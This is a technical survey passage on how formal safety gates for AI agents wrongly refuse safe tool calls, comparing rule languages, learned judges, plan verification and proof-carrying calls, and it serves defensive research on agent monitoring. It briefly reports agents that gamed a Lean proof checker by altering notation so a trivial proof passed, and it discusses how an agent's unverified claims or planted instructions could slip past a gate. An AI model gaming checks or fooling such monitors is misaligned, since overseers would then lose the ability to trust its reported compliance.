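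Unmodelled tools mattered more on DTap. In the six domains outside medicine, they accounted for 15% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped during harmless tasks, close to the 13% reported earlier for attacks. All the guarded DTap runs, including the medical ones, contained 5,792 such calls. Of these, 2,728 were general shell commands, for which the practical remedy is to give the agent narrower tools. Another 835 were stock orders with no price, so the gate couldn't calculate their cost. Others went to tools that nobody had reviewed, including 44 calls to a tool for asking permission. Somebody could write descriptions for many of these tools.

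These gaps explain little of the fall in harmless-task success from 53.1% to 12.5% under the read-only permissions described earlier. Sankar and colleagues took the 1,918 harmless cases that the agent solved without the gate but failed with it, and sorted them by LeanGuard's first intervention.

| First intervention | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused to register a patient | 992 | 52% |
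| Refused a change that nobody had authorised | 810 | 42% |
| Could not determine the tool's effect | 67 | 3% |
| Failed closed for another reason | 36 | 2% |
| None | 13 | 1% |

Registering a patient also changes records, so the first two rows can reasonably be counted as configuration. Together they cover 94% of the lost cases. Only 103 cases, about 5%, were first blocked by a check that failed closed because something was missing or malformed. None of the losses came from failing to find a proof, because LeanGuard evaluates rules that Lean has verified in advance and doesn't search for a proof when a call arrives. NOMOS doesn't use a solver at run time either, so neither system's counts include solver timeouts.

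Granting write permissions could recover less than the 94%, because an agent that gets past the first refusal may be refused again. The shares also vary by domain. In finance, 89 of the 149 lost cases were first refused for a missing authorisation. The other 60 were first refused because of an unmodelled tool, usually for trading, so write permissions alone would not recover them.

With the gate, no direct attack succeeded in the travel, finance and legal domains, but no harmless task did either. Write permissions would give attackers more opportunities, so Sankar and colleagues treat the zero attack success rate as an upper bound on the protection that a deployment with those permissions would give.

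### What the NOMOS audit found

Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules also refused 381 of the 387 actions that NOMOS refused. The other six were all read-only lookups. But the rules contained the same mistake that led NOMOS to wrongly refuse three cabin upgrades.

The faulty rule blocks the flight-change tool whenever a reservation is in basic economy. It uses only the reservation number argument, so it can't distinguish a change of flights from a change of cabin alone. Step 2 of the procedure separates the possible causes. If the gate's vocabulary has another condition that compares the old and new flights, the rule is a bad translation and someone can rewrite it. If not, the vocabulary needs a new condition.

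In the audited sample, this rule refused 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. A language model reviewed them and accepted three as permitted. It rejected a fourth because it misread the clause that the rule also gets wrong, so the gate should have allowed that call too. It rejected the other 11 for reasons that the gate does not check, such as how the agent had presented the price difference. The model made many mistakes elsewhere in the audit, so these 11 may not all be violations, but correcting the cabin rule alone could let through any that are.

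NOMOS also has an automatic test for rules that are much too strict. It replays each rule over successful runs recorded without the gate, and flags any pairing of a rule and a tool where the rule would have refused at least 90% of that tool's calls. In telecom, the policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they make sense. In the replay, the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls when attached to the tool for restoring a phone line, so the builder could remove one pairing and keep the other. The test did not flag the cabin rule, because the rules together refused only 72% of flight-change calls in the successful airline runs.

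The number of changes the agent carried out is harder to interpret. The airline total fell by two-thirds, from 353 to 116, but the retail total fell only from 611 to 582, although the gate refused 208 retail attempts. In retail, 84% of the refusals were for a missing confirmation, which the agent could ask the customer for. In the airline tests, 61% were for a missing confirmation and another 23% were for cancellations that the policy did not allow.

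Whether the airline drop is a loss depends on the dispute about confirmations described earlier. If every change needs its own confirmation, the agent made 119 compliant changes without the gate and 113 with it, so almost no legitimate changes were lost. If one "yes" can cover a batch, compliant changes fell from about 223 to 113 with the gate. The results with and without the gate come from separate live runs, so neither difference is a direct count of wrong refusals.

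An agent may complete fewer tasks with a gate for reasons other than refusals. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent completed 38 of 48 runs without an attack or a gate, and 34 with the gate. The gate refused only three payments, two for a legitimate bill and one for a refund that the agent was sending to the wrong account. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

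The Slack tasks show how a weak vocabulary can lead to safe actions being refused. The compiler had attached a condition about payment recipients to messaging tools that have no such argument, so the condition never triggered. An automatic repair replaced it with a broader condition that refuses any target the user did not name. Attacks that succeeded through an executed call fell from 15 in 105 to none, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Legitimate Slack tasks often use a channel or link that the agent found by reading, and the broader condition cannot distinguish these from targets planted by an attacker.

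### Why a learned judge fails differently

Zheng, Li and colleagues (*StepGuard*, 2026) trained a small language model to judge whether an agent's actions are safe. They examined by hand all 575 errors it made on five benchmarks. Of these, 307 were false positives, in which the model marked a safe action or an entire safe run as unsafe.

The largest group, 134 cases (43.6%), was harmless use of sensitive tools. In another 79 cases (25.7%), the context contained something suspicious but the agent handled it safely, for example by ignoring a planted instruction. StepGuard wrongly classified poor work, such as inefficient planning, as a safety risk in 64 cases (20.8%). In 15 of the remaining 30 cases, the agent had authority to take an external action or carry out a broad task.

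These causes don't match the six above because StepGuard estimates risk from a description of the situation instead of trying to prove anything. The type of tool can therefore raise the estimated risk of a harmless call. A sound gate, by contrast, clears a payment whenever the required conditions hold, however sensitive the payment tool is. In some of StepGuard's errors, the model gave too little weight to authorisation that was present, which may look like a missing permission.

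The tests are also less informative about a judge. If an evaluator adds a sentence about authorisation and the verdict changes, either the new fact or the new wording may be responsible. Zheng and colleagues instead read each StepGuard error and assigned it one main cause, which takes more judgement than rerunning a gate.

The remedy is more or different training, which can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. After its first stage of training, StepGuard correctly classified 69.3% of safe cases and 91.1% of unsafe ones. A second stage, which gave more weight to the class with the higher error rate, raised accuracy on safe cases to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe cases to 86.4%.

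### Refusals with several causes

The procedure assigns one cause to each refusal, but some refusals have more than one. Suppose the agent proposes paying 100 euros by the express option while the gate has no information on whether the earlier 200 euros left the account. The fee is three euros and the bank never received the earlier order, so the total would be 853 euros. If the evaluator supplies only the bank's answer, the gate still refuses because it has no upper bound on the fee. If the evaluator describes only the fee, the gate still refuses because the total could reach 1,053 euros. The gate allows the payment only when the evaluator provides both pieces of information.

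The evaluator can instead make every available correction, then remove one at a time and check whether the gate refuses again. It refuses again without the bank's answer and also without the fee correction, so both are needed. But this test fails when either of two corrections would be enough. Suppose the 100 euros goes by the ordinary route for a department that has spent nothing, and the company meant the daily limit to apply per department. Either correcting the limit or asking the bank would clear the payment, so removing just one of these corrections doesn't make the gate refuse again.

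A better record lists, for each refused action, the smallest sets of corrections that would make the gate allow it. Six kinds of correction give only 63 combinations, and a deterministic gate can test them all once someone has prepared the corrections.

LeanGuard's counts show that calls are commonly blocked for more than one reason. On τ²-bench, 179 calls failed one of the two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of them failed nothing else. Removing the two rules would leave the other 15 blocked. Sankar and colleagues also sorted 15,291 calls stopped in DTap's harmless non-medical tasks by the kind of rule they failed. The category counts add up to 19,776 because a call that failed several kinds of rule is counted under each.

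Overlap also makes it hard to say how much a particular fix achieved. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 100 payments, 40 because it lacks only the bank's answer, 30 because it lacks only a description of the fee, and 30 because it lacks both. If the builder restores the bank connection first, that frees 40 payments, and adding the fee description then frees 60. In the opposite order, the fee description frees 30 and the bank connection frees 70. The final gate is the same either way, but the 30 payments that needed both fixes are counted towards whichever one comes second.

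## Using a richer rule language that can still always be decided

A builder can fix some wrong refusals without new evidence by changing the rules or the analysis. This applies when the rule language cannot express the difference between a safe action and an unsafe one, or when the gate checks a stricter condition than the exact one. The gate still has to reach an answer, so the builder looks for a decidable fragment, a restricted rule language in which some procedure always settles the questions to be checked.

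### Six payments and three gates

Under the cap of 1,000 euros a day, with nothing paid yet, the agent proposes payments of 60, 240, 90, 310, 150 and 80 euros to approved suppliers. They add up to 930 euros, so all six are safe.

A gate without memory checks only the current payment. If it allowed the 60 euro payment once, it would allow the same payment every time, and the seventeenth would bring the total to 1,020 euros. The same argument works for any amount, so a sound gate without memory has to refuse all six payments.

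A gate that can count payments but not add them up can clear at most ten payments a day, each of at most 100 euros, so it clears three of the six. A gate that keeps a running total clears all six.

| Payment | Running total | No memory | Counts payments | Keeps a total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 | refused | cleared | cleared |
| 240 | 300 | refused | refused | cleared |
| 90 | 390 | refused | cleared | cleared |
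| 310 | 700 | refused | refused | cleared |
| 150 | 850 | refused | refused | cleared |
| 80 | 930 | refused | cleared | cleared |
| Clear rate | | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The builder of the counting gate could choose other limits, such as four payments of at most 250 euros each, which would clear four of the six. No other limits would clear more, because to clear five the gate would have to allow at least five payments, so each could be at most 200 euros, and only four of the six are that small. A gate that rounds each payment up to the next hundred before adding it to the total clears five. It counts the first four as 900 euros, refuses the 150 because that would make 1,100, and clears the 80.

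Each gate treats some situations as identical, and a sound gate can clear an action only if the action is safe in all of them. A gate without memory treats a 60-euro payment in the morning the same as one in the afternoon, when 990 euros have already gone out, so if the second is unsafe, it must refuse both. A richer rule language can distinguish the two. Given the same history, a gate that uses it can clear every action the simpler gate could, and possibly more.

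The histories soon differ, though. Suppose the agent proposes payments of 950, 60 and 90 euros, in that order. The gate with a total clears the 950 and correctly refuses the rest. The counting gate refuses the 950 and clears the other two. The counting gate has cleared more payments but has a lower clear rate, two out of three compared with one out of one.

### From lists to arithmetic

The simplest rule language is a fixed list of permitted tools, payees or folders. Checking a call takes one lookup, but the list covers only what somebody thought of in advance. If an agent may edit only listed documents, the gate refuses edits to a new document until someone adds it to the list, even if the agent's user created it.

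Equality and Boolean conditions (and, or, not) remove that refusal. The rule "the document's owner is the user the agent is working for" covers new documents automatically. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is built around rules like this. Each rule permits or forbids some combination of a user, an action and a resource, optionally under further conditions (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a single applicable "forbid" overrides every "permit". The language has no general loops and most of its operations take constant time, so checking a request is fast.

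The next step up is linear arithmetic, which lets rules add values, compare them and multiply them by constants. Cedar supports this, as well as matching text against patterns. A Cedar rule can therefore require that the day's total plus the new amount is at most 1,000. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the host program has to supply the day's total with each new request. Given that total, the rule allows all six payments.

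If the gate has every value, it evaluates the condition. If some are unknown, it has to consider every possibility, which it can do with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This program searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, using built-in methods for subjects such as arithmetic and text. To show that an action is safe, the gate gives the solver everything it has established, plus the opposite of the safety condition. If no values fit, the action cannot be unsafe and the gate clears it. If the solver finds values that fit, they are a counterexample and the gate refuses. A fail-closed gate also refuses if the solver stops without an answer.

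For example, suppose the bank has confirmed 700 euros, the outcome of another 80-euro payment is unknown, and each new payment carries a fee of up to 3 euros. The agent proposes 150 euros. Write *p* for the amount that left the account in the uncertain payment and *f* for the fee. The gate asks for values with

*p* = 0 or *p* = 80, 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 3, and 700 + *p* + 150 + *f* > 1,000.

The sum is at most 933, so no counterexample exists and the gate clears the payment. If the agent had proposed 240 euros, the solver could return *p* = 80 and *f* = 0, for a total of 1,020. The gate would have to refuse, but the counterexample shows that it matters whether the bank received the 80-euro order. If it never did, the total would be at most 943.

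*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tests this method on 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, 612 of which broke a stated safety property. The verifier, built on the solver Z3, took 3 milliseconds on average and found all 612 violations, while testing each rule set on 1,000 random inputs missed 43 of them. The verifier raised no false alarms on the other 220 sets, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.7%. In a gate, a false alarm would be an over-refusal.

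These results depend heavily on the rules being restricted to yes-or-no values, ordered categories and bounded whole numbers. The method always reaches an answer for decision rules of this kind. It can run out of time on rules that cover a series of patient visits, although it never did in this test. A leading language model also classified all 832 correctly, at 5.9 seconds each, but it did not provide proofs.

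No procedure can settle every question about products of unknown integers. Multiplying an unknown by a constant avoids this problem because the result is linear. For example, 12 items at an unknown price *x* cost 12*x*. If the quantity is also unknown, the cost is no longer linear.

### Checking the rules before any call arrives

A solver can also examine the rules themselves. Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that translates Cedar rules into SMT problems. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable. The analysis can therefore prove that two sets of rules authorise exactly the same requests on the same data, or produce a request on which they differ. In Cutler and colleagues' tests on example policies, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

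Their example shows how this can catch an over-refusal before it affects any user. In a to-do app, one rule lets any user create a list and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Someone replaces both with a single rule that excludes interns. The solver finds an intern's request to see his own lists, which the old rules allowed but the new one refuses. Limiting the exclusion to creating lists fixes the mistake.

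Cedar ignores any rule that hits an error during evaluation, which a safety gate should not do. If the ignored rule was a "forbid", a "permit" elsewhere may then authorise an unsafe action. Cedar's validator checks rules against a description of the data and catches most such errors in advance. A builder who uses Cedar in a fail-closed gate should deploy only validated rules and refuse a request whenever evaluating any rule produces an error.

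### Counters and past events

Suppose the company changes the cap to 1,000 euros a day for each payee. The six payments all went to the paper supplier, which has now received 930 euros, and the agent proposes paying the cleaning firm 200 euros. A gate that keeps a single total would refuse the payment because it brings the total to 1,130 euros. If the gate kept a separate total for each payee, it would allow the payment, because the cleaning firm has received nothing so far.

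Ray labels each counter with the payee and the day, so a new day starts a new counter and nothing has to be reset. A trusted clock has to supply the date. Storage grows with the number of payees and days seen, but the time to find a counter grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Other policies depend on what happened earlier, not on how much. LeanGuard has three operators for these policies. PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event. ONCE means that a matching event happened earlier. SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

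The table shows what a gate would do if its builder used each operator in turn to express this rule: the agent may pay a supplier only if someone has verified the supplier's account number and nobody has changed it since.

| Before the payment | Safe? | PREVIOUS verified | ONCE verified | Unchanged SINCE verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account verified, then invoice read | yes | refuses | clears | clears |
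| Account verified, then number changed | no | refuses | clears | refuses |

PREVIOUS causes an over-refusal in the first case and ONCE causes a false clear in the second. Only SINCE gets both right. The gate doesn't have to reread the whole history to evaluate it. It can store one yes-or-no value *s* per supplier and update it after every event:

new *s* = *q* or (*r* and old *s*),

where *q* means that the event verified the account and *r* means that it left the number unchanged.

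As Sankar and colleagues explain, each operator can also have a time window and a scope. In the rules they wrote for DTap, a sensitive action needs a confirmation from the last ten minutes. A scope restricts the operator to events that involve the same user, conversation or resource. Without a scope, a change to one supplier's account number would block payments to every supplier.

The τ²-bench retail policy depends heavily on such conditions. Before changing an order, the agent has to authenticate the customer, look up the order's status and get the customer's confirmation. A gate with no access to past events could not check whether any of these steps had happened, so it would have to refuse every change.

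Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's evaluator gives the right answer for every formula and history. But LeanGuard's basic conditions are ordinary Lean programs, which can express far more than Cedar's conditions, so no automatic procedure can answer every question about LeanGuard policies. People can still prove facts about a particular policy in Lean.

### Where automatic analysis stops

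Ray identifies a point at which policies with memory become impossible to analyse. He considers the most basic check, whether a policy ever forbids anything. This check is useful because a rule can have no effect without anyone noticing, like the payment condition NOMOS attached to messaging tools.

Ray's decidable fragment builds policies from three kinds of monitor:

- one that remembers a fixed number of values, such as who logged in, and tests whether later values are equal to them
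- one that keeps separate records for each payee or other key, where an action names one key and can read or change only that key's record
- one that keeps a fixed set of shared counters, for overall quotas

Counters can only go up. A condition can compare one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant, but never with another counter. No monitor can use information from another, and an action breaks the policy if any monitor rejects it.

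For these policies the question is in PSPACE, so a computer can answer it using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the policy, though the running time may still grow exponentially. Ray's proof uses two simplifications. First, a counter that has passed its highest limit never drops back below it, so the analysis can treat all values above that limit as one. With a cap of 1,000 euros, it has to distinguish 1,002 values: 0 to 1,000, and "over". Second, a sequence of actions that breaks one payee's cap still breaks it after all actions involving other payees are deleted, so the analysis needs to examine only one payee, however many there are.

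Adding two shared counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero makes it undecidable whether a policy ever forbids anything. Two such counters are enough to build a Minsky machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. Ray constructs a policy in which each "tick" action carries out one instruction of the machine, and the only forbidden action is the tick that would make it halt. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the machine eventually halts, so a procedure that could always decide whether a policy forbids anything would solve the halting problem.

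This result concerns analysing a policy in advance. Enforcing the same policy is easy. The gate stores the current instruction and two numbers, executes one instruction per tick, and refuses the tick that would reach the halt. It can be sound and complete because it never has to predict whether the halt will be reached. Undecidability does force over-refusals when a gate has to judge a whole program.

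Many practical rules fit Ray's fragment directly, but some common ones do not.

| Rule | Fits directly? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay out at most 1,000 euros a day | yes | One rising counter per day |
| Pay each payee at most 1,000 euros a day | yes | One rising counter per payee and day |
| Pay a payee over 100 euros a day only after verifying the account | yes | Uses only that payee's record |
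| Send nothing after the user revokes access | yes | One stored yes-or-no value |
| Keep payments minus refunds within 1,000 euros | no | The counter has to go down |
| Never refund a customer more than they have paid | no | Compares two counters |

The last rule shows why Ray bans comparisons between counters. The difference between two counters that only rise can go up and down, so allowing comparisons would bring back the kind of counter he excluded.

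A builder who insists on rising counters may pay for it in refusals. Suppose the policy limits payments minus refunds, the agent has paid out 930 euros, and a supplier refunds 310. The net total is 620, so another payment of 240 is safe. A gate that only adds up payments gets 1,170 and refuses. A gate that subtracts refunds clears the payment with one extra calculation. (If refunds never exceed payments, the balance always stays between 0 and 1,000, so the builder could also return to the fragment by treating each possible balance as a separate state. That makes for a very long policy.)

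The richer counter is therefore better for run-time clearances, but the builder loses the assurance that software can check every policy written in the language. Whether that matters depends on how many policies there are and how often people change them.

### Coarse and fine analysis of a script

When a call contains a script, the gate may have to check everything the script could do. It usually checks an approximation, a set of outcomes that includes every one the script can produce and perhaps some it can't. If every outcome in the set is safe, so is the script. The gate over-refuses when the only unsafe outcomes in the set are ones the script can't produce.

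Suppose the company has paid out 500 euros today and the agent submits a script that divides 300 euros between two suppliers. The script reads a number *x* between 0 and 300 from a file, then pays *x* to one supplier and *y* = 300 − *x* to the other. The day's total will be 800 euros whatever *x* is, so the script is safe.

An interval analysis records only the lowest and highest value of each variable. Here it finds that *x* and *y* each range from 0 to 300. It adds the two maximums to get 600, which brings the day's highest possible total to 1,100, so the gate refuses the script even though the two suppliers can never both receive 300 euros. An analysis that also records relations between variables uses the fact that *x* + *y* = 300 to get a total of 800, so the gate allows the script.

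Storing an interval for each variable takes two numbers per variable, while storing limits on the sum and difference of every pair takes memory that grows with the square of the number of variables. Analysis with arbitrary linear relations can take exponential time. A builder can save time and memory by running the finer analysis only on scripts that the coarse one refuses.

Loops are hard for both. If a script pays every invoice in a file, the analysis has to find a statement about the total that stays true however many times the loop runs. If it finds only a weak one, such as "the total is at least 500", the gate has to refuse.

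### Verifying a whole plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent write a plan in a small language without general loops. Each step makes at most one tool call or hands over to a ready-made plan for a standard procedure. Conditions on earlier results determine which step comes next. Soteria verifies the plan before the agent uses any tools.

For each step of a plan, Soteria builds a formula describing every situation in which the plan could reach that step. A tool call adds whatever the tool guarantees about its result, and a branch adds the condition for taking it. Where branches meet, the formula keeps them as alternatives, which loses less information than merging them into one range. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path follows the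 policy. Soteria also logs the calls and records where each value came from, so it can enforce policy rules such as "the refund amount must come from the customer's reservation".

In one example, the agent plans to look up a flight reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancel it. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer has not taken any of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without that check. The agent then receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

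With the whole plan, a gate can check rules about future actions. He et al. use the rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A gate that checks only the write can't establish that the read will follow, but a verified plan includes the read on every path to the end. This helps only as long as the agent follows the plan. If it stops after the write, Soteria can report the missing read but can't prevent the violation.

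Soteria can enforce a plan in two ways. Strict mode runs only fully verified plans and blocks any call that the current step doesn't include, which causes over-refusals. For example, if a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup while the plan is at the cancellation step. In the other mode, the plan is only guidance, and a monitor checks each call against the policy and allows the lookup. The monitor needs no solver because it compares the call directly with the recorded history.

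In tests on airline tasks, Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans when agents could build on ready-made plans for standard procedures, and 38 of 60 when they could not. Strict mode would have had no plan to run in the remaining cases. In their main tests, He and colleagues used guided mode, which can still let an unverified plan go ahead under the monitor.

With Soteria, no agent broke the written specifications in any of the main tests, as expected, since the monitor blocks calls that would break them. The effect on useful work is less clear. With Claude Opus 4.6, 88% of airline tasks succeeded without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, the same model completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any guardrail, but the second figure includes completions that broke the rules. He et al. do not report how many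 of the lost completions would have followed the rules.

They also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, which checks calls one at a time, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The advantage of planning over checking single calls may therefore be small in some settings.

### What a richer language costs

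Even when a rule language is decidable, a solver may need far longer than a user will wait, and a fail-closed gate refuses the action whenever the solver times out. Soteria allows Dafny 10 seconds for each step of a plan. The simplest way to avoid these refusals is to run the solver when the policy is written, so that when a call arrives the gate only has to evaluate conditions. A time-out then delays a policy update instead of blocking an action. LeanGuard and Soteria's monitor both avoid using a solver at run time, but a gate that has to reason about unknown values or whole scripts may need one.

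Richer rules are also harder to write. LeanGuard's rules for the 43 tools in τ²-bench take 583 lines of Lean, including 288 lines for the 14 airline tools. Writing the rules took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three benchmarks, with a language model producing the first draft. They still found wrong and missing specifications when they audited the results. A builder who can't express a distinction in a weak language has to refuse both cases, but a stronger language lets the builder express the distinction wrongly. For example, using ONCE where the policy needs SINCE produces a false clear that the weaker language would have ruled out.

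A richer rule language also requires more trusted code. A fixed list needs a lookup, while a daily cap needs stored totals, a reliable clock and exact handling of prices. A solver adds its own code and the translation into its language. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* treats that translation as trusted code and tests it against a separate program that enumerates the possibilities. The Cedar team went further. They proved properties of a model of the Cedar language in Lean, then ran many random tests comparing the model with the program people use.

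### Measuring the gain from each language

None of these studies measures the clear rate for each rule language. Ray proves where his boundary lies but does not test how it affects the clear rate. The Soteria study switches off parts of the system one at a time while keeping the same specifications. Cutler and colleagues compare Cedar with two other policy languages, mainly on speed.

An experiment to fill this gap would start with a recording of an agent's ordinary work, including the state of all relevant records each time the agent proposed an action. Experts would write an exact reference policy. Several authors would then write rules for that policy in each language, with equal time, trying to clear as many actions as possible without clearing any that the reference forbids. Several authors are needed because one author's skill could be mistaken for the expressiveness of the language.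 For example, the counting gate clears three or four of the six payments, depending on which numbers its builder picks.

Before measuring anything, the researchers would check that every rule set is sound. For rules about single calls, a solver can search for a request that the rules allow but the reference forbids. Rules that depend on earlier calls need a proof that covers every possible history, and this proof is automatic for policies within Ray's fragment.

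Each gate would then process the recorded proposals, with the labels recalculated to match the actions that gate had cleared. Runs with a live agent would follow. The results should include the clear rate for each tool, the safe actions that each language clears but the language below it refuses, and the refusals caused by time-outs. They should also include the time per decision, the hours spent writing rules, the number of rule sets that failed the soundness check, and the amount of trusted code.

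The gain from a richer language would depend heavily on the agent's work. An agent that only looks up records may need only equality conditions, while one that pays suppliers needs at least a running total. If most refusals come from missing permissions, as in LeanGuard's DTap tests, even the richest language will prevent very few refusals.

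## Changing what is submitted: proofs, evidence, corrected actions and human approval

Some refusals happen because the gate lacks a fact or because nobody gave permission, and a richer rule language cannot prevent them. Preventing them requires changing what the gate receives, but not its policy. The agent can attach a proof to its call, the host program can look up a missing fact, the agent can correct the call, or a person can approve it. Proofs, trusted evidence and corrected calls preserve the gate's guarantee, but a person's approval sometimes replaces it, and safety then depends on how often that person makes mistakes.

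### Letting the agent supply the proof

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. The solver ran out of time on the batch of forty 5-euro invoices diagnosed earlier, although it only needed to check the case where the bank accepts them all. Finding that shortcut takes insight or a long search, but a program can check it in two steps, however it was found.

A gate can take advantage of this difference by leaving the search to the agent. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety and the recipient checks the proof before running it. Ciliberto and colleagues apply it to tool calls in a system they call Proof-Carrying Contracts. The user's rules become a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools. Each call goes through these steps:

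1. The Airlock reads the current records and publishes the part that the agent is allowed to see.
2. The agent sends a call and a proof written in Lean, and names the published view on which the proof is based.
3. The Airlock writes down the statement that the proof has to establish. This is the call's obligation, which it derives from the contract, the model of the tool and the published view.
4. Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program, tests whether the proof establishes exactly that statement.
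5. If it does, the Airlock runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

The Airlock has to write the statement itself, because an agent that chose its own statement could prove something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation instead, so that a proof of a trivial statement appeared to prove the required one. They suggest building the statement directly in the kernel's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

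The agent can find the proof with Lean's automatic tools or a separate model trained to prove theorems. A bad prover can cause refusals but not false clears. To guard against a bug in the checker, a builder can run several independent checkers and require all of them to accept, so that one correct checker is enough to stop a false proof.

### The travel budget with proofs

In the main example, a travel agency's agent books a three-night trip under a contract with a 2,000-euro budget, fees included. Each hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

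The contract has no nightly cap, so it doesn't rule out the plan that the 600-euro cap refused earlier, with one night at 900 euros and two at 500. If the agent has committed *s* euros and a booking can cost at most *q*, the agent has to prove that

*s* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

The three bookings need proofs that 0 + 900, 900 + 500 and 1,400 + 500 are each at most 2,000. Lean can prove these automatically, so the Airlock clears all three.

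For a simple budget, an ordinary gate that adds up the bookings would be easier to build. Proofs help more when nobody has worked out the exact rule, or when no program can decide it for every call. The contract's author only has to state what must stay true and describe what the tools can do. The Airlock can then check a proof about one call.

A builder who already has a fixed rule can keep it. If someone has proved that the rule is safe, the agent can produce a proof for any call the rule allows by combining the general proof with the rule's verdict on that call. A practical design could therefore apply the rule first and ask for a separate proof only when the rule refuses.

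Each proof covers one call and does not show whether the agent can finish the job. For example, a first night at 1,500 euros satisfies the inequality, so the Airlock clears it, but only 500 euros remain for the other two nights. The budget is still protected, but the agent may fail to complete the trip.

### When no proof arrives

The Airlock refuses every call that lacks a valid proof. Sometimes no proof exists because the call could break the contract in a situation that the published view doesn't rule out. In other cases the obligation is true but the agent can't find a proof. No general procedure can find one for every true obligation, and a long search can run out of time because the records keep changing.

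Between calls, the Airlock runs short control steps that reread the records and, if necessary, act to keep the contract. Each request includes the number of these steps that its proof allows for. For example, a company with a 1,000-euro daily limit has already paid 900 euros, and subscriptions can add at most 2 euros per step. The agent wants to pay 90 euros. If it allows for three steps, the highest total is 900 + 6 + 90 = 996 euros, so the obligation holds. If it needs ten steps to find the proof, the highest total is 900 + 20 + 90 = 1,010 euros, so the obligation is false and the agent has to start again from a newer view, even if no subscription has charged anything.

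Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, but they report no measurements of how often agents find the required proofs, how long the search takes or how many tasks the agents complete. They leave these questions to a future evaluation, so the method's effect on over-refusal is unknown. Simple sums should cause few problems, but obligations that involve hidden records or many possible outcomes could be much harder to prove.

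A safe call counts as an over-refusal in the clear rate if its proof is missing, invalid or too late. The evaluator has to record each call when the agent decides to make it, before the search for a proof begins. Otherwise, if the agent dropped every call for which it found no proof, the gate's clear rate would be near 100% even though the agent did very little work.

### Reading the fees

A proof can't make up for a missing fact. Suppose the bank now charges a fee on each of the six payments of 60, 240, 90, 310, 150 and 80 euros to approved suppliers, and fees count towards the daily limit of 1,000 euros. The gate knows only that each fee is at most 10% of the payment.

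| Payment | Total without fees | Highest possible total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 | 66 | cleared |
| 240 | 300 | 330 | cleared |
| 90 | 390 | 429 | cleared |
| 310 | 700 | 770 | cleared |
| 150 | 850 | 935 | cleared |
| 80 | 930 | 1,023 | refused |

The bank actually charges 2%, so all six payments would cost 948.60 euros and the sixth is safe. The gate over-refuses because the evidence does not rule out a total of 1,023 euros.

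Now the host program reads the fees for the first five payments from the bank's records. Those payments cost 850 × 1.02 = 867 euros. The sixth fee isn't known yet, so the gate still has to assume 10%. The highest possible total is 867 + 88 = 955 euros, so the gate allows the payment.

One record would have been enough. Getting from 1,023 to 1,000 euros requires ruling out 23 euros of possible fees. Learning that the 310-euro payment had a 2% fee instead of 10% rules out 24.80 euros. The same fee reduction on the next largest payment, 240 euros, would rule out only 19.20 euros. If the gate reports the size of the gap, the host can choose the most useful lookup, which matters when lookups are slow or cost money.

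The fees must also be final. In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment example, the Airlock reserves the maximum charge for every payment and never lowers the reservation, because charges can arrive late. The five payments would therefore keep 935 euros reserved, and the gate would continue to refuse the sixth. To release the unused part of the reservation safely, the builder needs a record that the bank guarantees not to change, such as a settled statement.

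If the host looks up the fees before the gate decides, the gate clears all six payments on first submission, a clear rate of 100%. If the gate instead refuses the sixth payment and the agent resubmits it after the lookup, the clear rate is 5 out of 6 counting first submissions and 6 out of 6 counting intended actions.

### Which sources count as evidence

The agent could also tell the gate that the fees were 2%, but the gate must not accept this on the agent's word alone. If it did, an agent could get any refused payment cleared by making the right claim, and the gate would stop only agents that never made it. Even an honest agent may have misread a receipt or believed a false one.

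*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies this problem in agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages. In its example, an agent wrongly believes that a page is on an official domain. That false belief is enough to make a harmful action look permitted, even without a malicious instruction.

In one system, the model proposes an action, and each type of action has a separate list of facts that must hold. To send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the text must match what the user wanted and the attachment must be allowed. Separate programs examine the original page and issue certificates for these facts. A certificate records the type of fact, its value, where it appears, its source, the program that checked it, that program's confidence, the time and a trust label. The gate ignores any model output about these facts.

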